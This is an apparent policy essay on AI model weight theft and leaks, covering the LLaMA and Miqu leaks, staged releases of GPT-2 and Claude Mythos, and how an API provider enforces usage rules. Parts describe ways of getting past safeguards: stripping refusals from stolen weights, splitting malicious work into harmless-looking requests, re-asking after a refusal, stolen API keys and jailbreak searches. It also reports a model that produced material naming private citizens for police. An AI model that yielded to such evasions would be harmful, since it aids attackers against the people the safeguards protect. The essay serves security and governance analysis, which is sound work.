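Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by how long a task they can complete. It finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. A stolen copy's lead over open models can thus become more valuable even as it gets shorter, provided the doubling time falls by a larger proportion than the lag.

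All these figures count from the day a closed model became public. Delaney and Acharya note that companies use their leading models internally for months before release. A thief who takes the weights as soon as training ends gains those months too, which is why Delaney and Acharya expect states to try to steal unreleased models.

### When thieves take every version

A stolen model ages, which limits the damage from a single theft but does little to limit the damage from repeated ones, as Anthropic's 2026 releases show. There is no sign that anyone stole these models, but suppose someone had. By Raschka's measure, Fable 5 set a new level in early June, and Fable 5.1 set a higher one at the start of September. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 and so surpassed Fable 5. A thief with only the June model would have lost any lead over models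 with published weights by then, after five months at most, and a thief with only the September model would have had a lead for 64 days.

By then Fable 5.2 was about to be released, and no open model had matched it by 3 December. Someone who stole each version as it came out would have had a better model than any available for download almost continuously since June. The older copies would have become outdated just as fast, but the thief would no longer have been using them.

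A single theft leaves a regulatory gap for a few months, until the stolen model is no longer exceptional, but repeated theft keeps that gap open permanently. The developer also can't rely on a new version to give every user better safeguards, because the thief gets the improved model too and can remove its refusals for another few thousand dollars.

Repeated theft is harder to hide than a single theft. If each separate break-in had a 30 percent chance of discovery, a thief would have about a 12 percent chance of completing six unnoticed. But a recruited employee, or malicious code in a supplier's software, could give a thief standing access without repeated break-ins, and later copies might then add little to the risk of discovery. States are best placed to arrange that kind of access, and they have the chips to make full use of what they take.

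### Does secrecy buy much?

A developer might reasonably ask why it should accept slower research to guard its current model if anyone can download a comparable one within months. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models already matter more to criminals than restricted frontier models do. In this account, most cybercrime involves many ordinary tasks rather than a single difficult one, and a gang that can run a decent model privately can speed up a lot of them. Such a gang has little reason to steal a frontier model when it can download a good one for free.

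In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its fortune from. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that its researchers had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

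However, an average lag can hide a large gap in one skill. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested the model on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the victim's machine, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

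So stealing a closed model that month would have given a thief little extra help with web pages but a great deal of help with breaking into browsers. The gap was widest in the skills that developers had most reason to restrict.

The delay that secrecy provides is worth more if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, before general release. Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to everyone, within about five months. If a criminal group had stolen Mythos Preview in April, it could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, though, and some of the delay will go to waste. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the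 safety group SaferAI, who argues that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

There is less evidence on biology. AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities, and a lag in software is a poor guide to laboratory work. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A stolen copy would lack the safeguards that run outside the model, and the thief could remove the rest. Defenders also can't protect millions of people overnight, as a software update can, so they can do less with a delay of a few months. Secrecy helps here mainly by limiting how many people have the model in the meantime.

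The case against secrecy also depends on open developers continuing to publish their best work. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. A longer delay, or a decision to leave some abilities out, would let a stolen closed model stay ahead of open models for longer. So would a ban on open weights, which Mozilla says Washington debated and declined to adopt in 2026.

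## Meta's LLaMA in 2023: a restricted release that leaked

Nobody has confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier developer, so the best evidence of what happens to release rules once outsiders have a copy is a leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights for anyone to download.

### What Meta released, and to whom

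Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, and that the largest version was competitive with Google's best.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The licence allowed research but not commercial use, which Meta said would help prevent misuse. Applicants filled in an online form. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, they gave Meta an email address, and the company vetted them before letting them download the files. 80 Level reported that Meta turned down many people, including industry researchers, for no reason they could see.

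Meta kept only one of the four powers, the power to choose users. Approved researchers ran LLaMA on their own machines, where Meta could not watch what they did, update the model or take it back. Meta relied on them to follow the licence instead. The LLaMA case therefore tests only whether a developer can keep choosing who uses a model after a single copy leaks.

### How the copy spread

A user called "llamanon" leaked LLaMA by posting a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to switch off. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the leak to Friday 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the Thursday evening, Indian time. After the leak, someone proposed adding the torrent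 to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to "save bandwidth", and included the link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process.

The leaked files were genuine. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer who had both the leaked and official versions said they matched.

By his own account, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, looked through the files he had already received from the torrent because the full download was going to take more than 16 hours. One file contained the leaker's personal download link, which still worked and fetched LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He copied everything within 90 minutes to Cloudflare, a hosting company with a storage service that doesn't charge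 for outgoing data.

Meta reacted quickly, but its response made almost no difference. The four models totaled 235 gigabytes, and the download script in shawwn's GitHub repository could fetch them all in 98 minutes.

The hardware was less of an obstacle than people first thought. The Verge quoted Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research lab EleutherAI, as saying that most people did not own machines that could run the largest version at all. But one user was already running it on a single rented chip for $1.50 an hour, by storing the weights at 8 bits each. On 10 March a programmer released llama.cpp, free software for running the models on ordinary computers. Three days later, Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* listed people running the smallest version on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The model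 ran very slowly on these devices. The phone took 26 seconds per token, though the next day someone got an older phone down to one second.

### What the takedown requests achieved

Within days, Meta began asking websites to remove the copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that one user's repository had gone offline after a request from Meta, and that the head of Hugging Face had cautioned users against uploading the weights.

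The largest removal was on GitHub. On 20 March a contractor working for Meta sent the site a copyright notice against Presser's repository (Meta, 2023). The contractor had reviewed a sample of the copies made by other users and alleged that most or all of the copies infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Presser's repository held a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so the removals did not take down the weights themselves.

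It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, since an algorithm rather than a person sets the numbers. Meta did not have to settle that question to get copies removed, because American hosting companies usually take material down after a formal complaint and leave the dispute to the parties. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a Business Insider report on Meta's awkward position of using copyright to protect its own model while arguing against copyright claims over AI elsewhere.

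The torrent stayed up. The user Neko-Institute-of-Science even put a converted copy back on Hugging Face as *LLaMA-7B-HF*, with a link to a torrent of all four sizes dated 4 April, a month after the leak. The takedowns probably deterred some people who would have clicked on a link but would not have searched for one. Otherwise, they worked only on companies with a legal department and a reason to respond to takedown requests.

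### Who kept to the licence

The best-known early model built on LLaMA was Stanford's Alpaca, which came out on 13 March, ten days after the leak, when most people with leaked copies had only just got them to run. Everything the Stanford team wrote suggests that they got the weights with Meta's permission rather than through the leak. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA, banned commercial use because LLaMA's licence did, and asked Meta for guidance before publishing any weights of their own.

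Stanford's Alpaca project used LLaMA under Meta's licence, but it also made the leaked copies more useful. LLaMA as Meta released it could only continue a text, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. The Stanford team paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples of instructions with good answers, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. Five team members compared the result blind with the OpenAI model that had written the examples. They preferred Alpaca in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model in 89. The team published the examples and the method, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could repeat the work.

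The team also put up a public demonstration with a content filter, but later took it down because hosting costs money and the filter was inadequate. They could take it down because it ran on a service they controlled, but they couldn't stop people from following the recipe at home, as they acknowledged when they published the recipe.

Companies seem to have respected the licence as well. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) expected LLaMA to end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms, and predicted a race to build a fully open equivalent. In April, Together AI started a project to recreate LLaMA's training data, about 1.2 trillion tokens, in a form that anyone could use. The company probably wouldn't have done this if it had felt free to use the leaked file. Even Presser, who had done more than almost anyone to spread the weights,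 warned his readers to expect Meta's lawyers if they started charging for access.

Hobbyists mostly ignored the licence. Users on 4chan wrote a guide to installing the model. Presser distributed it under his own name, so anonymity does not fully explain why hobbyists ignored the terms. He was betting that Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing individuals over something it advertised as open. The people who obeyed had a business or an institution to protect, and they expected Meta to care what they did.

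Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it. He seems right about the rule, which still restrained the people least likely to cause harm. But two researchers quoted by The Verge, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, knew of no documented case of the widespread malicious use that people had predicted for language models. They were writing within days of the leak, and about models much weaker than today's.

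### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's technology subcommittee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023). The senators put "leak" in quotation marks in their opening sentence and argued that Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a message in which a scammer poses as somebody's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

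They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. The number matters because the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with 100 recipients and 63 percent with 1,000. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so even a strict approval process could have approved many people.

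The senators also asked whether Meta had considered offering LLaMA through an API or letting researchers run it on Meta's own computers. Either would have let people use the model without giving them the weights, though the senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research that closed systems don't. They asked about Meta's risk assessments, takedown notices and future plans, all of which the company could still act on, but they did not ask it to get the weights back.

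Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with commercial use allowed. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) describes a policy against using the model to break the law or to harass or defraud people. The licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, as Fortune (2023) reported. Meta could realistically enforce the permission rule, because few companies are that large and all of them have lawyers. It had no practical way to check whether a stranger was using a downloaded model for fraud.

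Biderman had worried that the leak would damage trust and make it harder for people to release models. Meta kept releasing them anyway, and by November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models over 600 million times, according to Fortune (2024). The leak may have made Meta's decision easier, but the company had other motives. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to its commercial success.

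### Miqu, January 2024

The Mistral leak was similar, but the company hardly tried to stop it. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" put a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, VentureBeat reported. He said the model was an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2.

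Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral, commenting *Might consider attribution* on the model's page. He did not demand a takedown. The Decoder reported that the model still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. But Mensch said the company had made good progress since training it, and a fight would have lost Mistral goodwill among the developers who used its open models.

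Mistral had given its customer a watermarked copy that was also compressed, with fewer bits per weight than the original. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer responsible. The compression delayed users only briefly. They converted the file back into a format suitable for further training, though this does not restore the lost precision, and began merging it with other models. The creator of one merged model, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, warned in capital letters that it came from a leaked asset, had no licence, and was for use at the reader's own risk. That warning would presumably deter a company's lawyers, but hobbyists downloaded the model anyway.

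### How a leak by a recipient differs from a theft

Because Meta and Mistral had handed out the files themselves, they were better placed to trace and pursue a leaker than the victim of a theft would be. Meta had a list of the people it had sent links to, and the leaker had left one of those links in the torrent. Presser thought Meta could identify the person simply by going through the list. The leaker had also agreed to a licence, so Meta could have accused them of breaking its terms. A thief who breaks into a developer's servers is not on such a list and has not agreed to a licence, although trade-secret law may still apply.

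Meta's remedies were strongest against a public posting, and even then they did not recover the weights. If a recipient had instead quietly passed LLaMA to a foreign government, Meta probably would not have known, and it would have had nowhere to send a takedown notice. A criminal group selling copies privately would have been nearly as hard to reach, and the licence would not have restrained either one.

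There are good reasons not to generalize too much from this leak. LLaMA needed little hardware, whereas a large current model needs several servers, so fewer people could run one that leaked today. LLaMA also had no trained refusals to remove, so we can learn little from the leak about how much protection refusals give. Above all, Meta had no strong reason to fight the leak. It had built LLaMA for researchers, and suing enthusiasts would have looked terrible. If the weights of a truly dangerous model leaked, police and governments would help the developer, and hosting companies would probably search for copies without waiting for a complaint. That might keep the model off every large website, but it would do much less about torrents and nothing about copies already on private drives.

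The release of Llama 2 in July 2023 also let anyone legally download a newer Meta model, so people had little reason to keep using the leaked one, and Meta had little reason to keep pursuing copies of it. As a result, nobody knows whether companies would have kept respecting the original licence for years while hobbyists and foreign rivals used the model for free.

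## Claude Mythos in 2026: staged release when copies can skip the stages

Meta gave every approved researcher the LLaMA weights at once. Four years earlier, OpenAI had tried a more gradual approach with GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, partly because people might use it to generate fake news stories (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

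### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI's six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. OpenAI worked out the plan as it went along and, according to MIT Technology Review, adopted the term "staged release" only in May. Some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution, and others a publicity stunt.

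Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners studied how people might misuse GPT-2. In August OpenAI (2019) said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the full model. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Although other developers had released larger models by then, OpenAI finished the schedule to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. It published the full weights partly to help people detect GPT-2's output.

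OpenAI could not undo any of these stages, because each one put weights on the internet. The only decision left was whether to publish the next larger model, and that depended on keeping its weights secret. Someone who stole the full model in February 2019 would have had it nine months before the public, whatever OpenAI learned from releasing the smaller ones.

### From 50 organisations to everyone

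Anthropic released Claude Mythos in stages in 2026. It kept the weights on hosted servers and varied who could use the model and with which safeguards, so it could reverse any stage.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for early use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Presumably, then, the weights sit in more than one place and each cloud provider has to protect them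 too, even though the list of users is short.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

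Maintainers had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many unfixed ones, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details now. This keeps the flaws hidden only while the weights are secret, because someone with a stolen copy of the model could use it to look for the same flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in sectors mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic also said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed.

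The general release came one week later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the new safeguards as "now robust enough". The company may have finished its testing that week, or the earlier announcement may have been out of date when it appeared. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

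Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, are the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers. These are separate AI systems that check what users ask for. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards weren't there, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

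The split has continued, apart from the suspension that began on 12 June. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

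### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI's parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI wanted to admit people through identity checks and objective criteria, and opposed having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

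By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, software for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes one for a test system but won't aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will aim it at a live website for defenders with permission to test the site. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use phishing-resistant logins.

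OpenAI trained its first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more capable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are likewise the same underlying model with different limits on what users may do. These distinctions disappear when someone steals the weights. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5. A thief who copied GPT-5.5 would have to train away its refusals, which costs little, and one who stole the Cyber version could skip most of that work.

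### What the stages are for

A staged release lets the developer learn how people misuse a model while few people have it. Anthropic reported in September that its latest review, which covered December 2025 to August 2026, found malicious cyber operations only on models weaker than Fable and Mythos. This is decent evidence that vetting and classifiers were deterring or stopping abusive customers, but it doesn't cover stolen copies, whose use would not appear in Anthropic's records.

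Time between stages also lets the developer repair safeguards, although the repairs don't apply to stolen copies. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on an Opus model first, because mistakes there would do less damage. It then deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers too strict, so that they blocked some harmless requests, and planned to loosen them as it learned more.

For Mythos, the strongest reason for staging was to give defenders time to patch. By early June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the slow part was now verifying, disclosing and fixing them. A patch works against every attacker, including a state with a stolen copy of the model, so this benefit holds up much better after a theft than the other benefits of staging.

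### The 63-day head start

A theft would have shortened the time defenders had before an attacker got the model. The general release on 9 June came 63 days after the announcement on 7 April, so a thief who took the weights on day *d* would have had the model for 63 − *d* days before the public got one of its class. No such theft is known, and the table shows only what the dates imply.

| Date of theft | Who could use the model by then | Days until general release |
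|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | 105 |
| 7 April (day 0) | about 50 organisations | 63 |
| 17 April (day 10) | the same organisations | 53 |
| 2 June (day 56) | the same, with about 150 more on their way in | 7 |
| 6 June (day 60) | the initial partners and any newcomers already admitted | 3 |

The date in the first row comes from *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a blog post on whether the company followed its safety policy. Staff began using the model on 24 February, and some launch partners had it weeks before the announcement. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a much more capable model, and it did so on 7 April. The post argues that the duty began earlier, when the first outside partners got access, but the policy doesn't define "public deployment". The definition makes no difference to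 a thief, because a model is worth stealing once it works, and Mythos had been in use for six weeks by 7 April.

A thief's lead also depends on the defender. Someone who stole the model on day 10 would have had no lead over Microsoft or Apple, which were already using it. The same thief would have had it 46 days before Anthropic announced access for the second group, which included water companies and health care organisations. These organisations run a lot of software that the first partners maintain, so they would have benefited from some patches in the meantime, though they would still have had to install them. The first partners were also unlikely to check a hospital's own code.

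After 9 June, a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would still have been far better at hacking than what Anthropic offered ordinary customers. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers kept routing those tasks to Opus 4.8. The unrestricted Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview.

That lead could have lasted until GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to anyone who could download it, about four months (120 days) after Glasswing began. A theft on day 10 would have given a lead of about 110 days over defenders outside the vetted programmes, and a theft on day 60 would have given about 60 days. The table's three-day figure is therefore right for general use but badly understates the advantage in the area that most worried Anthropic.

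### The April incident

Some people got access to Mythos Preview outside its staged release, though they didn't take the weights. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed the story, including the claim that the users had not used it for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) described the forum as a private Discord chat. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the users reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

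Anthropic's August risk report describes the contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. This is probably the same event, since both accounts involve Mythos Preview, April 2026 and a vendor's systems, and the two weeks of access in Anthropic's account match the period from 7 to 21 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, which could have come from a journalist or someone who had seen the forum.

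The details don't match perfectly, since Anthropic described a few contractors at data-labelling companies, while the press described a forum group that included one contractor. An API key is a kind of credential, so both could describe the same event. But neither the press accounts nor the published summaries of Anthropic's report connect the two, and two separate leaks in the same month are possible.

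In both accounts, the users had access to a service that Anthropic still controlled. Once Anthropic confirmed the contractors' access, it could cancel the key and review what they had done. Thezvi thought it unlikely that they had worked on biological weapons and would have worried most about distillation. If the same people had copied the weights on 7 April, they would have had the full 63-day head start, and Anthropic could not have cut off their access or reviewed their use of the model.

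The incident also suggests that far more people may have access to a model than those on the published list of partners. Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people had used its models through human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of their warnings. Anthropic later reviewed the saved transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. Most of these people presumably never had access to Mythos Preview, but the contractors in the incident reached it through the same kind of platform.

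### What survives a theft

The table applies the three theft situations to each purpose of a staged release.

| Purpose | A state keeps a copy secret | Criminals use or sell copies | Someone posts the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about misuse | works for customers but misses the state | works for customers, and victims may reveal more | misses everyone who runs a private copy |
| Repairing safeguards | works against everyone except the state | works against people without a copy | works only on the hosted service |
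| Giving defenders time to patch | still helps, but the state can look for flaws too | still helps, with less time for each flaw | helps only if defenders move faster than everyone else |

If a state secretly steals the model, much of a staged release still works. Most criminals still lack the model, and each patch also closes a possible way in for the state. But the developer probably doesn't know about the theft, so it has no reason to hurry. It may keep a water company waiting two months for access because it assumes no attacker has the model yet.

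If criminals have copies of the model, the first warning may come from their victims. The developer could then give likely targets earlier access, provided that investigators can tell the model was used in an attack. That may be hard, because a flaw looks the same whether a person or a machine found it.

When someone posts the weights, the developer knows at once that its list of approved users no longer keeps attackers out, though it still keeps out defenders who aren't on it. After the LLaMA leak, companies generally followed Meta's licence while hobbyists ignored it, so a hospital's lawyers would probably tell its security team not to use a leaked copy of Mythos. Many security teams like it would also lack the servers to run the model. The developer could help them by quickly opening its hosted version to more defenders, while keeping its monitoring and identity checks.

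### When keeping defenders out does harm

Restricting access does harm even without a theft, because excluded defenders can't use the model to check their own systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another week of restriction prevents 100 units of harm from misuse and causes 30 because excluded defenders miss flaws. Restriction is then clearly worthwhile. But if attackers responsible for 80 percent of the potential harm from misuse already hold stolen copies, restriction prevents only 20 units and still causes 30.

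With these numbers, restriction stops being worthwhile once holders of stolen copies account for more than 70 percent of the potential harm. The real threshold is probably lower, because a missed flaw does more harm when attackers are looking for it with the same tool. Restriction may still be worthwhile if a state steals a copy and uses it on a few targets. It almost certainly isn't after a public leak, though few cases will be that clear. The developer has to estimate who holds a stolen copy, and if it hasn't noticed the theft, it will assume that nobody does.

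A good reply is that more users would not have sped up patching very much. If maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, another thousand organisations scanning the same software would mostly have added to the backlog. Anthropic chose its first partners largely because so many others depend on their code, and one fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many machines. The reply is weaker for organisations with old equipment or software of their own, since nobody else will find those flaws for them.

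### Time to adapt, and who gets it

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the main argument for the restriction, that the software industry needed time to prepare. Nobody expected the restriction to last. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and GLM-5.3 arrived even sooner. The argument holds as long as defenders do enough in the meantime, and finding 10,000 flaws in under two months is a strong start, even if many had not yet been fixed.

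A theft weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. One criminal group with a rented server can make only a few serious attempts a day, so it matters a lot whether one group has the model or thousands do. The partners also used far more computing power to look for flaws than such a group could afford. A state could come closer to matching them, and it needs to find only one flaw that the partners miss.

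The objection to Glasswing that seems hardest to answer is about who gets early access. Anthropic, a private company, chose the first organisations to use the model in discussion with the US government. All eleven launch partners were American, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products that compete with those of companies not on the list. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after the June expansion, it had approved about 200, at most 0.1 percent of them.

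OpenAI's programme reached more people, but a security team that wants both companies' best models now has to satisfy two sets of rules. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale. Such a body could make admission fairer and spare defenders from applying twice, but it would have no more power over a stolen copy than Anthropic does.

The blog post on Anthropic's August report makes a related complaint, that Mythos 5 remained invitation-only while models the post describes as equally capable, such as GLM-5.3, were free to download. Anthropic could answer that GLM-5.3 is one more reason to patch quickly, not a reason to make a second tool widely available. But the case for limiting access to a short list of users weakens as more attackers obtain comparable models, whether by download or theft.

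Admitting more defenders through an API also carries less risk than Meta took when it distributed LLaMA's weights. An intruder who compromises a Glasswing partner's account gets some use of the model, as in April, until Anthropic notices and closes the account. A developer that suspects someone has already stolen the weights therefore has good reason to admit vetted defenders sooner, since delay now protects less and the extra accounts don't put more copies of the weights into circulation.

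## Claude behind an API: usage policies, misuse monitoring and distillation

The developer's usage policy sets what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's policy for Claude forbids, among other things, designing weapons and spying on people without their consent. A separate policy bars customers in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic enforces both through checks that work only on requests that pass through systems it can monitor.

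Anthropic's full September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes dozens of operations that the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are better evidence of how enforcement works than of how often it succeeds. The report also excludes operations that nobody detected.

### From sign-up to ban

The first check is on identity and payment. If Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a barred country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it. People get around this with VPNs (which hide a user's location), foreign phone numbers and stolen cards. Stealing a paying customer's API key works even better, because the thief's requests appear under the customer's name. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist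 attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys.

The model itself may then refuse a request. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less consistently once the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user asked again and got similar material, which named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

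Classifiers block some requests that the model would otherwise answer. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. All of them were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mostly clerical help. But the classifiers allowed two projects on toxins, as Anthropic had designed them to, because the same research could lead to painkillers or poisons.

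The remaining steps happen after Claude has answered. Anthropic keeps logs for most customers, and its investigators look for patterns across many requests and accounts. This matters most when people split up their work to hide its purpose. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets spread its programming over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full plan. Investigators who connect such sessions can ban every account they link to the group, which is much more effective than blocking one request.

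Anthropic shares what it has learned with other AI companies, governments and sometimes victims. It also receives tips, such as a warning from OpenAI about users OpenAI had already removed, which led Anthropic to a network of fake political commentary in Kenya.

### Why longer data retention helps

How long a provider keeps records limits what its investigators can see. Suppose an attacker uses Claude for 21 days before anyone notices. If the provider deletes records after seven days, investigators see only the last third of the campaign and probably miss how it began. With 30 days of records, they can see all of it. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests and answers, so investigators have little beyond what the automatic checks flagged at the time.

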